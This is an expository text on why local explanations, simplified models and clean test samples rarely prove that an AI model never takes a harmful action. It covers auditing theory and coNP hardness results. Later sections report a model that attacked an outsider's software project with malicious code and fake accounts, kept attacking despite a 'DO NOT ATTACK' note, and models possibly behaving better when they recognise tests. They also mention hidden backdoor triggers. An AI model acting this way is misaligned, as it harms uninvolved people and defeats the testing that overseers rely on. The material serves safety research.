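The evidence that a simplified version of a neural network behaves like the original is usually only empirical. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well such versions predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 200,000 sequences of matching brackets, with twenty types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening ones. Transformers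 use "attention" to determine how much each earlier symbol influences the next prediction. The researchers simplified the numbers that control attention in the second layer and compared the simplified networks with the originals.

On familiar bracket patterns, reducing these numbers from 32 dimensions to four left the prediction unchanged nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original networks remained almost perfect, but the simplified ones often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated what the networks could do. Another simplification, which made the network attend to a single earlier symbol, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so someone who studied only that version would have missed some of the network's mistakes.

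Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java code. In one case, they simplified a single attention component and compared the simplified and original networks' predictions of words that had appeared earlier in the code. The two networks agreed on 75% of these predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages absent from the training data. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs do not always reduce agreement. The networks were small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time.

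*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found related problems in larger models from five families, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. It tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers now often use to study language models. These networks translate a model's internal activity into a short list of active "features" with labels that people can read. The study rephrased sentences and compared the twenty most active features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. When a single word was replaced with a synonym, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of network. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, it was between 0.13 and 0.54. An overlap of 0.13 means that the two lists share only about five of their twenty features. In one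 example, a small rewording of a request about culturing a pathogen changed the features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

Some of these changes may come from the model itself, which may treat the two sentences differently. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's behaviour, to prove a limit on how far the model and substitute can differ for every input in a region around one sentence. Retraining the substitute reduced this limit by about 90%. The limit holds without exception in that region, but each proof covers only one layer of the network and only inputs near one sentence.

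Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to adapt the substitute to unfamiliar inputs. They argue that such inputs make a model use different directions in its internal space from those the substitute has learned, so they realign the substitute to match. In one test, they gave GPT-2 prompts designed to elicit false statements and replaced part of its internal activity with the substitute's version. This changed GPT-2's prediction error by 0.047 before the realignment and by 0.0014 after it. Realignment takes less than three seconds on the smaller models, but it requires about 2,000 samples of internal activity on the new kind of input, so it can't adapt the substitute to inputs that nobody has thought of.

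These failures matter most for claims that something is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a mechanism missing from a substitute can still exist in the original, since the two may reach the same output in different ways. Ladner and Althoff add that a substitute with too few features may lack one for an unsafe concept. An auditor could then search the substitute thoroughly, find nothing dangerous, and wrongly conclude that the model contains nothing dangerous either.

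### Choosing the input domain

One objection is that the full domain is the wrong standard, because many of its inputs never occur. Simas acknowledges that some of the 4.3 billion inputs are implausible as handwriting. *PACE* (2026), which presents a method for shrinking forests of decision trees, argues that preserving the original's predictions on inputs unlike the data is "of limited practical relevance". Some combinations are impossible, such as a medical record of a pregnant man in a system where only women can be pregnant.

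*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that including impossible inputs can make explanations unnecessarily long, because they repeat facts that the constraints already guarantee. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) gives the program that computes explanations a formula $\varphi$ for the background knowledge, so that it checks only inputs that satisfy the formula. A "never" claim can be restricted to possible inputs in the same way.

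For example, suppose people send requests to the four-input controller through a form that allows the urgent flag only for operations in the sandbox. The form excludes the four inputs with sandbox = no and urgent = yes, including the one that leads to deletion, and the controller never deletes on the other twelve. That guarantee is as good as one for the full domain as long as every request comes through the form. If someone finds a way to send requests directly, or an engineer changes the form without knowing why the rule was there, the controller can delete.

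Restricting the domain can also change which features appear in an explanation. If only women can be pregnant, then being pregnant is a sufficient reason for any output that a classifier gives to all women, even if the classifier never uses the pregnancy feature. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous or redundant and remove them by preferring explanations that cover more of the possible inputs.

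Most systems have no exact rule for which inputs can occur, so researchers estimate one from data. *PINE* (2026), another method for shrinking forests, gives each input a score $s(x)$, with lower scores for more plausible inputs. It guarantees identical predictions only in the region

$$\mathcal{X}_{\text{ID}}(\alpha) = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid s(x) \leq \tau(\alpha)\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the full domain and the parameter $\alpha$ controls the threshold $\tau$. The threshold is calibrated on data so that the region contains a chosen share of ordinary inputs. If that share is 95%, about one ordinary input in twenty falls outside the guarantee.

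A score like this estimates which inputs people have sent in the past. It doesn't limit what they can send, and as Simas notes, an input's absence from a sample does not show that its probability is zero. The difference is largest when someone is trying to cause harm. About one in a million random requests to the twenty-feature controller leads to a deletion, but an attacker who knows the right combination needs only one request. Attackers can also use ordinary-looking inputs. Ladner and Althoff's rewordings used ordinary synonyms, so a filter for implausible text might well have let them through.

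Language models make the problem harder because they accept almost any text. GPT-2 reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but a user can still type them, and nobody has a formula $\varphi$ that separates the prompts that could matter from the rest. The realistic domain also changes when people find new uses for a model or connect it to new sources of text.

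A restricted domain is much safer to rely on when the system itself enforces it. The digit classifier's software, for example, reduces every image to one of the $4^{16}$ inputs before passing it to the tree. The fifteen-block result therefore holds for any submitted image, including one designed to confuse the classifier. A forest that PINE has made smaller could be protected in a similar way if the system scored each new input and sent any that scored above the threshold to the original forest. The combined system would then give the same predictions as the original forest on every input, even if the score described real inputs badly.

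## How far local explanations reach beyond the decisions they explain

The digit classifier's fifteen-block result covers a domain that the software enforces. A local explanation applies only within a region of inputs, and most methods describe that region vaguely or not at all. Unless the region is clearly described, an auditor cannot tell which other decisions the explanation applies to.

### The region of each kind of explanation

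Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, write a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. Here $R_x$ is a region that contains the input $x$, and $g_x$ is a simple rule intended to match the model throughout that region. The common methods differ in how much of this pair they supply:

| Explanation | Region | Rule inside the region | Reliability inside the region |
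|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-type scores | None | None | Not applicable |
| Gradients and LIME | A small neighbourhood of $x$, usually without exact limits | A weighted sum of features | Unknown unless someone measures it |
| Anchors | All inputs that meet a stated condition | Same output as for $x$ | A stated probability |
| Sufficient reasons | All inputs that share the values of $x$ on the features in $S$ | Same output as for $x$ | Certain |

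Shapley-type scores do not fit the form, because it is unclear which region or which simple rule they would correspond to. They do carry some information about the rest of the domain, though. SHAP usually averages over many reference inputs, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make use of the fact that its scores $\Phi_i$ for one decision add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output:

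$$\Phi_1(x) + \dots + \Phi_n(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(z)]$$

Suppose the four-input controller receives a request with approved = yes, sandbox = no, urgent = yes and keyword = yes, and all sixteen inputs are equally likely. If deletion counts as 1, *approved* scores about −0.234 and each of the other features about 0.057, for a total of −1/16. Since the controller did not delete this time, we can infer from the total that it deletes on one input in sixteen, but not which one. For the twenty-feature controller, the total would be about minus one millionth, and an estimate based on a few thousand inputs would almost certainly be zero. An exact total of zero would prove that the controller never deletes, but calculating it requires the exact average over all possible inputs.

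Gradients and LIME imply a region where their explanations apply but don't specify its boundary. A gradient defines a linear function that matches the model very near $x$, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat its region as a small ball around $x$, though the gradient doesn't determine the ball's radius.

Anchors, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years after LIME, defines the region by a condition, such as "urgent = yes" or a range of incomes. An anchor's coverage is the probability that a random input meets the condition, and its precision is the probability that an input meeting the condition gets the same output as $x$. For a request that the four-input controller does not delete, "urgent = yes" has a coverage of 50% and a precision of 87.5%, because one of the eight urgent inputs leads to deletion. "Approved = yes" has the same coverage and a precision of 100%. Günther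 and colleagues call an anchor with 100% precision perfect. If every input has some chance of occurring, a perfect anchor is a sufficient reason. With continuous features, such as weight, it could still have exceptions at isolated values whose probability is zero.

Precision works like the local score of a δ-sufficient reason, so a high value is no protection against rare failures.

A counterfactual explanation gives an input on which the model's output differs from its output on $x$. If a program proves that this is the nearest such input, the explanation also defines an exact region, because every closer input gets the same output as $x$. For example, suppose $x$ is the request with approved = yes, sandbox = yes, urgent = no and keyword = no. The nearest input that leads to deletion differs from $x$ in all four values, so the controller does not delete on any of the other fifteen inputs.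 Practical methods usually search near $x$ until they find an input with a different output, without proving that no closer one exists, so they only establish the model's output on that one other input.

### Auditing explanations from outside

A company that uses a model to screen job applicants has an incentive to give explanations that make the model look fair. It controls both the model and the explanation method, and earlier research found that people can manipulate these methods to produce the explanations they want. The company may also refuse to reveal its model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore studied whether a regulator or a group of applicants could detect false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive.

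In their framework, the auditor gets $n$ inputs drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with the model's output and explanation for each, and nothing else. The local loss of an explanation is the share of its region on which the simple rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(g_x(z) \neq f(z) \mid z \in R_x\big)$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this measure because the average loss can be the same whether a few people get terrible explanations or many get mediocre ones.

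Low loss is easy to achieve with a small enough region. If the region contains only $x$, the rule can simply repeat the output, and the explanation is perfectly accurate and useless. The size of the regions therefore matters as well. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality $\lambda$ as the smallest probability mass of any region:

$$\lambda = \inf_x \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}(z \in R_x)$$

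Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the data the auditor needs. For any auditing method and any sufficiently small $\lambda$, there is a classifier with a set of explanations of locality $\lambda$ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least one third whenever

$$n \leq \frac{c_0}{\epsilon} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}$$

The auditor tolerates an error of $\epsilon_1$ in the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ in the share. The larger of the two is $\epsilon$, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When the tolerances are small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of samples grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. The theorem applies when at least one feature varies continuously, and it holds even if every region is a simple box and every rule is that the output is the same throughout the region.

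Suppose the auditor collects a million applications, and each explanation's region covers one in a billion applicants. The chance that a given region contains another of the collected applicants is about one in a thousand. About 999,000 of the explanations therefore have no other applicant to be checked against, so the auditor couldn't tell if the company had invented them. The other thousand or so have one comparison each, which is too few to tell whether a rule fails on 10% of its region.

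Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor cannot, in general, combine these thousand weak comparisons into a good overall estimate. They construct two groups of classifiers that receive identical explanations. About half of the explanations exceed the threshold in one group, and slightly more than half do in the other. The decisions provide no information about which group the classifier belongs to unless enough sampled inputs fall into the same region.

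They also prove that auditing works when regions are large. One method splits the data in two and uses the second half to check the explanations given for the first. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda \gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2}$$

samples, which again grows as $1/\lambda$. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the model in their regions. An accurate explanation can still mislead, for example by leaving out a protected feature that would also have been enough for the decision, as in Lisa's admission.

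The lower bound describes the worst case, so some explanations with small regions may be easier to audit. The bound also assumes that the auditor has limited access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants and campaign groups can never guarantee trust from decisions and explanations alone, and that an auditor would need more access, such as to the model's parameters or training data.

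### Three spheres

In practice, the size of a region depends on the model and the number of features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with simple data and a simple classifier. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. A random input is equally likely to come from each sphere. The classifier outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two.

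Now take an input on the outer sphere and explain it with a ball around it and a linear rule, the form that gradient methods imply. A linear rule makes one flat cut through the ball and assigns a different output to each side. If the ball is large, it contains curved pieces of all three spheres, and no flat cut can separate the middle sphere from the other two. If the ball is small enough for a flat cut to work, it contains very little of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any such explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers a region with a probability mass of at most

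$$3^{1-d}$$

In two dimensions this limit is 1/3. With ten features it is about one in 20,000, and with twenty it is $3^{-19}$, or about $8.6 \times 10^{-10}$, which puts $1/\lambda$ above a billion. Even 10,000 correct explanations with regions of this size would together cover less than 0.001% of ordinary inputs.

The limit falls so quickly because, in high dimensions, a patch's area shrinks much faster than its width. Halving the width of a small patch on a circle halves its share of the circle, but on a sphere in twenty dimensions it divides the patch's share by $2^{19}$, or about 524,000.

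A one-sentence global explanation of the same classifier is that it outputs −1 exactly when the input lies at distance 1 from the centre. This is correct on all the data, in any number of dimensions. The theorem therefore shows a weakness of flat rules in round regions, and an explanation that could mention distance from the centre would avoid this problem.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect local explanations of images to often apply only to small regions. A saliency map is so specific to one picture that its implied linear rule would work on almost no other natural picture. They consider Anchors useful and auditable for tables with few columns, because it searches for conditions with high coverage. The image version of Anchors instead pastes parts of the original onto other pictures, so the region consists mostly of images that nobody would ever submit.

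### What an explanation rules out

Even a correct explanation of one decision may rule out almost nothing about how the model behaves on other inputs. Günther and colleagues test this by comparing what an auditor knows before and after receiving the explanation. Suppose the auditor knows only that the model belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Seeing the output $f(x)$ rules out every function in the class that gives a different output for $x$. The explanation may rule out more functions, and Günther and colleagues call it informative if those that remain form a less complex class than before.

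Complexity here means Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one draws $n$ random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the class that fits the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of this fit over repeated draws. If the functions consistent with an explanation can fit random labels elsewhere as well as the full class could, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model behaves on random inputs.

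For linear functions, a gradient settles everything, because the output and slope at one point determine the whole function. But the result changes if the function may also have tiny, steep ripples. The gradient at a point then describes the ripple there and carries no information about the overall slope. Several popular methods have the same problem when the auditor knows little about the model:

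| Explanation | Not informative if the auditor knows only that the model is | Informative if the auditor also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function | its gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| Counterfactual | a differentiable function | its output changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has at most a given depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has at most a given depth |

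The result for SHAP is more surprising than the one for gradients, since SHAP scores depend on averages over much of the domain. But a deep tree can match any finite sample by giving each point its own leaf, and these leaves can be so small that they barely affect the averages, so the scores at $x$ stay the same. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple. They also find it hard to imagine that current methods satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

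Their definition measures general knowledge of the model rather than evidence for or against a particular safety claim. Any reduction in complexity, however small, counts as informative. Conversely, a counterfactual can be uninformative under this definition and still refute a universal claim, as the contrastive reason {*approved*} refuted "never deletes".

One remedy is to attach a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one with a radius $r$ and a limit $\delta$ on how quickly explanations change within $r$ of $x$. For functions with bounded gradients, a gradient alone is not informative, but adding this guarantee makes it so. Most of the information comes from the guarantee, which someone has to establish for every input within $r$ of $x$.

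### Good local fit and new inputs

Other work in learning theory reaches a more favourable conclusion. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, describe results they proved with Plumb and Talwalkar on whether explanations fitted to a sample still hold on new data. They pick a random input $x$ and a nearby input $x'$, and measure how badly the explanation of $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$:

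$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g_{x'}(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

Here $N_x$ is a distribution over inputs near $x$. If this error is small on the sample and the neighbourhoods overlap heavily, their bound implies it is likely to be small on new inputs too. The bound depends on the overlap through a factor $\rho$, which, for a sample of $m$ inputs, equals 1 if all the neighbourhoods are identical and can reach $\sqrt{m}$ if none overlap, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. A similar bound links good local explanations to the accuracy of the model's own predictions on new data.

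In experiments with neural networks on standard regression tasks, Nagarajan and Li found that neighbourhoods could be wide enough to overlap without making the explanations much worse. In these experiments $\rho$ grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$, so a hundred times as much data would multiply it by about 2.5, compared with 10 in the worst case.

These results are compatible with the auditing theorem. Both are much weaker for small regions than for large ones. Nagarajan and Li acknowledge that their bounds become "prohibitively large" for high-dimensional data, which is also where the three-spheres example has its most extreme effect.

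The bounded error is also an average over ordinary inputs. For the twenty-feature controller, one could explain every decision with the rule "does not delete" and treat the whole domain as the neighbourhood of each one. The neighbourhoods would overlap completely, and the average error would be about one in a million on both the sample and new data. The explanation would generalise well but still be wrong about the only input that leads to a deletion.

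### What a clean sample supports

A simpler approach is to ignore the explanations and count failures. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. The rate at which this chance falls to 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean sample. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such samples would have contained a failure.

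An auditor who sees 10,000 decisions without a deletion can therefore put the upper bound on the deletion rate at 0.03%, which still allows 300 deletions in a million decisions. To support a claim of less than one in a million, the auditor would need about three million decisions without a deletion. Attaching a saliency map to each decision would not change this calculation, since the maps guarantee nothing about decisions outside the sample.

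A proved sufficient reason can strengthen an estimate based on sampling, because it shows where sampling is unnecessary. Suppose an engineer has proved that a controller never deletes anything when a request has approval, and 99.9% of requests have it. A sample of 10,000 ordinary requests would include only about ten without approval. If the auditor instead draws all 10,000 from the requests without approval and finds no deletions, the upper bound on the deletion rate is 300 in a million for those requests and 0.3 in a million for all requests. That overall bound is a thousand times lower than the one from 10,000 ordinary requests with no deletions. If proofs covered every request, no sampling would be needed and a proof would replace the estimate.

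The same formula shows how much access to a model helps in checking explanations. An auditor who can run the model on random inputs from a stated region doesn't have to wait for applicants to fall into it. If the model's outputs match the explanation's rule on all of 300 such inputs, the explanation's local loss is at most about 1%, however small the region is.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

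The $3/n$ bound assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, but someone looking for a failure does not choose inputs that way. If an auditor tests the twenty-feature controller on 10,000 random inputs, there is a 99% chance that none of them leads to a deletion. The bound is then 300 in a million, which is correct for random requests but doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the combination that triggers a deletion.

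An attacker who doesn't know the combination that triggers a failure can search for it, using each response to decide what to try next. Testing a larger sample of ordinary inputs is a poor defence, because a failure can be too rare to appear in any realistic sample and still be easy to find by deliberate search. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no feasible number of queries would reveal. Outsiders may also be able to plant triggers by tampering with training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested such attacks might be easier than previously believed.

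### Models that recognise tests

Even without an attacker, test inputs may differ from real ones in a way that affects the model. The four-input controller never deletes when *sandbox* = yes. Testers who ran it only in the sandbox could try all eight combinations of the other features and see no deletion. They could even prove that *sandbox* = yes is a sufficient reason for not deleting. But they would learn nothing about what the controller does outside the sandbox, the only place where it deletes.

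A language model may infer from the details of a task that someone is testing it, even though it has no input labelled *sandbox*. This complicates the results of an investigation that AISI published in October 2026, after one of its tests went wrong. In July, AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

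In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether other models would do the same. Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target, and the researchers measured whether it attacked someone else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did so, in 300 and 500 runs respectively.

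If the runs were independent, the $3/n$ bound would be 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. But the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios, three times for Opus 5.5 and five times for GPT-5.5. If a model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the repeats would add no information, and the bound for both would be about 3%. In either case, the bound applies only to scenarios like these 100.

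The models' reasoning suggests that the two clean results have different implications for other situations. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, its main stated reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that hold back for this reason might attack more often where attacking is easier. These explanations of individual decisions add information that the failure count leaves out, but they are weak evidence because they come from the models themselves and the researchers had no way to verify them.

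Newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning much more often raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model would behave as intended. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs, although the model identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or only better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about the cause, but AISI's report leaves the question open.

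A model may also suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so counting only written suspicions may miss some. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs of unwritten suspicion in about 29% of transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that these signs were most frequent in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. Tests of the most worrying behaviour may therefore be the least representative of ordinary use.

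Asking a model about its decision doesn't solve the problem, because the question is a different input from the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation and added up to sixteen pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all sixteen, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

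Models can also misbehave in a test because they believe that nothing in it is real, which would inflate the measured rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had said that the maintainer it attacked in July was part of a simulation, but the maintainer was real, and OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use.

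## Whether local explanations can add up to a proof

A clean sample, however large, leaves room for failures that nobody has seen. A collection of local explanations can remove that room if it meets three conditions. Write each explanation as a region $R_i$ and a rule $g_i$ for the model's output inside that region, as in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditing framework. Then $m$ explanations prove that the model never takes action $a$ if, for every $i$,

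$$f(x) = g_i(x) \neq a \quad \text{for all } x \in R_i$$

and the regions together contain the whole domain:

$$\mathbb{F} \subseteq R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_m$$

Local explanations that each give a rule for one region of inputs can together prove that a model never outputs a given action in a domain, if they meet three conditions. Each rule must match the model throughout its region, which LIME and saliency maps don't guarantee. None of the rules can output the action. The regions must also cover the domain, meaning that every input in it lies in at least one region.

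These conditions don't depend on how many decisions an auditor has seen. If a million explanations of approved requests all give *approved* = yes as the reason, together they contribute only one region.

### Fifteen inputs out of sixteen

Four sufficient reasons for not deleting come close to covering the domain of the four-input controller:

| Sufficient reason | Inputs in its region | Inputs not covered by the rows above | Total covered |
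|---|---|---|---|
| approved = yes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| sandbox = yes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| urgent = no | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| keyword = no | 8 | 1 | 15 |

All four reasons apply to the request with approved = yes, sandbox = yes, urgent = no and keyword = no. An auditor who obtained every minimal sufficient reason for that single decision would know that the controller doesn't delete on fifteen of its sixteen inputs.

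The sixteenth input is the one that leads to deletion. No correct explanation of "not delete" can cover it, so more of them will never cover every input. Knowing which inputs remain uncovered is still useful, because any failure must be among them. Here only one remains, so the auditor can find the counterexample with a single run.

Suppose an engineer changes the controller to ask a person on that input and leaves the other fifteen outputs unchanged. The four explanations remain correct because the change lies outside their regions, and one run on the sixteenth input completes a proof that the new controller never deletes. Engineers can seldom repair a neural network this way, because retraining it to correct one output can change others. The auditor would then have to prove every region again.

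### When one region is enough

The repaired controller also has a single-region cover. It never deletes, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for "not delete", and that reason's region is the whole domain. A conditional claim such as "never deletes when approved = yes" also needs only one region, which its condition defines.

A program that explains a single decision can arrive at the empty set. Bassan and colleagues describe a method that starts with all features held fixed and tries to release them one at a time. A feature stays released if the features still fixed form a sufficient reason. With yes/no features, each release doubles the number of inputs in the region. For a controller that has twenty features and never deletes, the region grows from one input to all 1,048,576 in twenty steps. The last step has to show that the controller does not delete on any input, which is the original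 claim.

The method stops earlier on the original four-input controller, and its result depends on the order in which it tries the features. For the request with four separate reasons, it releases the first three features it tries and keeps the fourth, so each run finds one reason and covers eight inputs.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sufficient reasons for one decision can grow in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input features. For example, a controller might have twenty safeguards and delete only when fewer than ten are on. If all twenty are on, any ten of them form a minimal sufficient reason for not deleting, which makes 184,756 reasons. All of these are needed to cover the safe inputs, because an input with exactly ten safeguards on is covered only by the reason consisting of those ten.

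### Which output to explain

The number of explanations needed also depends on what they explain. A model with twenty yes/no inputs might turn left if an even number of them are "yes", turn right if an odd number are, and never delete anything. Changing any one input reverses the turn, so a sufficient reason for either turn must fix all twenty inputs and covers only one combination of them. Explaining the turns across the whole domain therefore takes 1,048,576 explanations. If the auditor asks why the model did not delete anything, one explanation covers the whole domain, because no inputs need to be fixed and the empty set is a sufficient reason.

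To ask the second question formally, the auditor replaces the model $f$ with a function that records only whether it took the action:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All outputs other than $a$ now count as the same, just as "proceed" and "ask a person" did for the four-input controller. Any sufficient reason for a left turn is also a sufficient reason for not deleting, so this change can enlarge regions but never shrink them. If a claim is about what the model never does, an auditor who collects explanations of what it did may gather a million times more evidence than the claim requires.

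### Finding a gap

Even with a list of correct explanations, an auditor may be unable to tell whether they cover the domain. A region that fixes several features is a list of conditions joined by "and", and a collection of regions joins such lists with "or". Logicians call a formula of this shape disjunctive normal form. The four regions in the table correspond to

$$\textit{approved} \;\lor\; \textit{sandbox} \;\lor\; \lnot\textit{urgent} \;\lor\; \lnot\textit{keyword}$$

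which is true on fifteen inputs and false on one. The regions form a cover exactly when the formula is true on every input, which makes it a tautology. Bassan and colleagues, who use the tautology problem in one of their own proofs, describe it as a classic coNP-complete problem.

Formulas in disjunctive normal form are no easier, as a comparison with 3-SAT shows. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula requires at least one of three terms to be true. The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" fails only when $x_1$ = no, $x_2$ = yes and $x_3$ = no, and the inputs with those three values form a region. An input outside every clause's region makes every clause true, so it solves the formula. The regions therefore cover every input exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

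Even if each local explanation is proven correct, the explanations together may not cover every input. An engineer could build a controller that never deletes inside a given list of regions and always deletes outside them. Each region would be a correct explanation, which is easy to confirm by reading the controller's rule. But proving that the controller never deletes would also require showing that the regions cover every input.

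The problem becomes easy if no two regions overlap. With yes/no features, a region that fixes $k$ features contains a share $2^{-k}$ of the domain, so regions without overlaps form a cover exactly when their shares add up to 1. The regions in the table can be rewritten in this way as "approved = yes", "approved = no and sandbox = yes", and so on. Their shares are

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{16} = \frac{15}{16}$$

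and the missing sixteenth is the deletion.

Even when regions overlap, the shares in any cover must add up to at least 1. So if every explanation fixes at least $k$ yes/no features, a cover needs at least $2^k$ explanations. If each explanation of a 300-feature model fixes thirty features, a cover needs more than a billion. A thousand explanations can form a cover only if at least one of them fixes nine features or fewer. Similarly, in the three-spheres example with twenty dimensions, each accurate explanation covered less than a billionth of the data, so covering all of it would take more than a billion explanations.

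### Why some proofs must be long

Unless NP equals coNP, no kind of explanation can yield a short proof for every controller that never deletes. Suppose each such controller had a proof that it never deletes, which a program could check quickly and whose length was at most a fixed power of the controller's size. Then the question of whether a controller never deletes would belong to NP, because its "yes" answers would have short proofs. But this question is also coNP-complete, so every other coNP question would belong to NP as well, and the two classes would be equal. Most researchers believe that they differ.

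This argument applies to lists of local explanations, to global explanations and to any other evidence that a program can check quickly. But it concerns the worst case, and many individual models have short proofs. For example, if a controller's last step can't output "delete", an engineer can quickly prove that the controller never outputs it.

"No feature matters" is a very short explanation, but on its own it isn't a proof, because nobody can check it quickly in general. Dividing the domain makes each check easier and increases the number of checks. For a model with twenty yes/no inputs, the choices include:

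| How the auditor divides the domain | Number of pieces | Work for each piece | Work to confirm the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | As hard as the original claim | None |
| Regions of sufficient reasons | From 1 to 1,048,576 | A coNP question about the features left free | Another coNP question if regions overlap |
| Leaves of a decision tree | The number of leaves | Reading one output | None |
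| Single inputs | 1,048,576 | One run | Counting |

### Decision trees and symmetrical models

In a decision tree, local explanations always add up to a proof. The tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the output. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the leaves together cover all possible inputs without overlapping. The conditions on the path to a leaf explain every decision made there. If no leaf outputs "delete", the tree never deletes. If a leaf does, an auditor still has to check whether any input can reach it, because its path might require an income both above 50,000 and below 30,000.

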